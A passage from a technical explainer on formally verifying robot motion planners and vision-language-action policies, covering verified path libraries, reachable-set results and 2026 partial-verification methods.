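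eₖ = [pₖ₊₁ − xₖ, pₖ₊₂ − xₖ, …, pₖ₊N − xₖ],

the differences between the next N points and the robot's present state. It doesn't need to understand a photograph or choose a route, only to reduce these differences, so two hidden layers of eight neurons were enough in most tests. One such network can follow many different paths.

As an example of what has to be proved, suppose the small network halves the robot's distance from the path at each step, and a disturbance can add up to 5 centimetres. A robot that starts within 40 centimetres of the path is within 25 centimetres after one step, 17.5 after two, and eventually about 10. The robot is safe if every obstacle is further from the path than these distances. The calculation is the same whether a person or a network with a billion parameters drew the path.

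For real equations of motion, the program chains 100 steps into one graph, as CLIPPER does, and bounds it over all allowed starting states and disturbances. The path passes if no reachable set touches an obstacle and the last set lies inside the goal.

### Building and using the library

A robot with only one verified path would always take the same route, even where the planner would sometimes go left around an obstacle and sometimes right. Nath and colleagues therefore store several. Before the robot starts, their program

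1. asks the planner for a path and discards it if the path itself hits an obstacle or misses the goal;
2. computes the reachable sets of a robot that follows the path with the small network;
3. stores the path and its sets if they pass, and otherwise asks for another path;
4. stops when the library has the desired size.

During the drive, the planner still draws a new path from the robot's actual starting point. The program then finds the stored path with the smallest sum of squared distances to the new one. The robot follows that stored path, so the planner influences the route but can't send the robot along an unverified one.

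The libraries in the tests were small. Nath and colleagues stored five paths for a planar quadcopter whose diffusion planner routed it either above or below an obstacle. With just two paths, the library imitated the planner's choices well, and the remaining error shrank as more were added.

They also prove that ln(1/α)/p draws keep the chance of having no suitable path to at most α, where p is the probability that one draw lands close enough to the planner's current path. With p = 0.05, 60 draws give a 95 per cent chance of a suitable path. A rare route with p = 0.001 would need about 3,000 draws for the same chance, and verifying that many paths could take days. The result assumes that there are no disturbances and that the small network can safely follow the planner's path and all those close to it.

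### How much safer the robots were

The next table gives the share of the planners' own paths that were safe in simulation. Nath and colleagues ran the plans first without feedback, then with the small network correcting the robot's course. The vision-language model, which plans from an image and a text prompt, drove a simulated vehicle.

| Planner | Robot | Paths tested | Safe without feedback | Safe with the small network |
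|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Planar quadcopter | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% |
| Flow matching | Planar quadcopter | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% |
| Vision-language model | Wheeled vehicle | 50 | – | 16% |

With the library, the figure is 100 per cent for the same starting regions. The program rejected every path it couldn't verify, so this isn't a measurement in the same sense. For the diffusion planner, the small network alone removed about three quarters of the failures, and the library removed the rest and proved that none remained under the model. For the vision-language model, most of the improvement came from the library, because following a path closely doesn't help when the path is bad.

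Verification also revealed a danger that testing would easily miss. For one quadcopter path, a million simulated flights produced only seven collisions, so a test of 10,000 flights would most likely have found none. The computed reachable set touched the obstacle. Because this set is an over-approximation, it can touch an obstacle that the robot never reaches, so Nath and colleagues go too far when they say the contact certifies that a collision is possible. The seven simulated collisions do show that it is possible. The distinction doesn't affect the library, which excludes any path that isn't proved safe.

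Another comparison used an unverified neural barrier function meant to correct unsafe commands on a simulated vehicle. Only 46.4 per cent of 1,000 runs stayed safe. The function's training had enforced the barrier condition only at sampled states.

On a real two-wheeled robot, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the routes from a photograph of the scene and a prompt. In one example, the robot had to avoid all the food and drink on the floor, and in the other it had to drive over the burger but avoid everything else. The robot stayed within the computed sets both times, although its small network had been trained only on paths from a different kind of planner. The TurtleBot study lacks such hardware evidence, but the evidence here is limited to two demonstrations, without a success rate.

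### What each method gives up

Verification in advance took far too long to repeat while the robot was driving. Verifying a 100-step path for the wheeled vehicle, equal to ten seconds of driving, took 101 seconds on a powerful desktop computer. Verifying five seconds of flight for a quadcopter with 12 state variables took 36 minutes. The TurtleBot's check has to finish in a fifth of a second, so it covers 10 steps instead of 100 and, as described, does not account for disturbances.

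In exchange, the library needs very little computing while the robot moves, and it can cope with some new obstacles. The reachable sets don't depend on where the obstacles are, so only the safety verdict has to be updated when the obstacles change. Nath and colleagues divided a large starting region for the planar quadcopter into a grid and stored the sets for a path from each cell. When the obstacles changed, comparing all the stored boxes with the new layout took 0.12 seconds. That is shorter than the interval between the TurtleBot's checks, and the comparison covers the whole path instead of the next two seconds.

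However, if the box in the corridor blocks every stored path, the robot would have to stop or compute new paths, because the method doesn't include a backup controller. A drone can't stop its rotors in flight, so its library would have to include a verified way to hover or land.

The stored proofs also apply only under the conditions the program checked. The 12-variable quadcopter could start anywhere within 10 centimetres of the planned position in each direction, but its starting speeds and angles had to match the plan exactly. Nath and colleagues allowed disturbances 25 times smaller for a learned dynamics model of the planar quadcopter than for the known equations. For a real robot, the allowance should be larger with a learned model, which usually has more error. Each proof also ends after 100 steps, so to continue, the robot needs a second library whose starting region contains every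 state in which the first path can end.

The two methods would probably work best together. A robot could follow verified paths by default, compare their stored sets with the latest laser scan, and use an online check for the short stretches that no stored path covers. Both methods still need a verified safe stop.

### Large robot policies in 2026

A proof can leave out the motion planner because the planner computes a whole path in advance. A vision-language-action model is harder to separate. It turns camera images and a written instruction directly into the robot's next movements, and the robot runs it again on new images before continuing. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), RT-2 builds on a model with 55 billion parameters and π₀ on one with 3 billion. These have about 400 and 22 times as many parameters, respectively, as the largest classifier in the VNN-COMP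 table.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a worst-case proof for such a policy in closed loop. Most of this year's attempts verify a small part of the policy and give a statistical guarantee, while the rest do only one of these.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, say that foundation models are far beyond what existing verifiers can handle, so they split the policy in two. A large model condenses the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons combines this list with readings from simple safety sensors, such as 11 laser distances, and picks the action. The verifier checks only the small network, searching for regions of sensor readings in which the network never picks a forbidden action, such as driving forward towards a nearby obstacle, whatever numbers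 the large model sends. A hallucination in the large model therefore can't cause a forbidden action in those regions.

The verifier took 45 minutes to certify 91.2 per cent of the possible inputs for a simulated Stretch, a wheeled robot, running an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model. The certificate is statistical, with 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume is unsafe. Outside the certified regions, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The shield removed all the violations in the tests. It changed only about one action in ninety, but the success rate fell from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent.

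Corsi and colleagues also tested a version of the policy on a real Stretch. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes when the shield was on, but collided in 27.8 per cent of episodes without it. It reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of episodes either way. The result is encouraging for a policy that moved from simulation to hardware without retraining, although zero collisions in 18 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of 15 per cent. The real robot's certificate was also weaker, with 97.6 per cent confidence and coverage of 77.1 per cent of the inputs.

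The conditions cover one action at a time, not where the robot ends up after many. They also cover only what the safety sensors measure. If 11 rays are spread evenly over 180 degrees, neighbouring rays are 31 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre, so a table leg easily fits between them. Corsi and colleagues also mention that a robot can't determine from laser distances that it shouldn't put a glass near the edge of a table.

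Verifying a camera-based policy also requires describing every image the robot might see. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a network that generates an image for each state, so a verifier can follow the loop from state to image to action. The paper reports results on four control benchmarks. Its proofs depend on how closely the generated images match real ones.

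In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call bounding the outputs of a whole camera-based policy intractable. They freeze the network that processes the image, reduce its output to 32 numbers, and bound only the small network that turns these numbers into arm movements. Even in this small network, they had to replace some components with ones that are easier to bound. Training then penalises the network if small changes in the 32 numbers could change the action too much.

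They asked how far the action can change if the camera moves by up to 1 millimetre and turns by up to 1 degree along each axis. These shifts are at least a hundred times larger than those in VNN-COMP's indoor camera benchmark, but the limit on the change comes from conformal prediction on 200 simulated runs, not from a worst-case proof. In a new run with a random camera shift, the largest change in any commanded movement stays below this limit with 99 per cent probability. Training with sets reduced the limit from 0.191 to 0.111, in the units of the robot's commands. Limiting the change in the action doesn't ensure that the arm avoids a collision. The policies also often performed poorly, and only three of ten tasks reached a success rate of 85 per cent.

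*CertVLA* (2026) comes closest to covering a whole vision-language-action model. It is a certified defence against physical visual attacks, in which someone alters what the robot's camera sees. The defence compares actions for consistency and calibrates its guarantee over entire episodes. Defending against such attacks is a narrower problem than checking whether the robot will drive into a plainly visible box.
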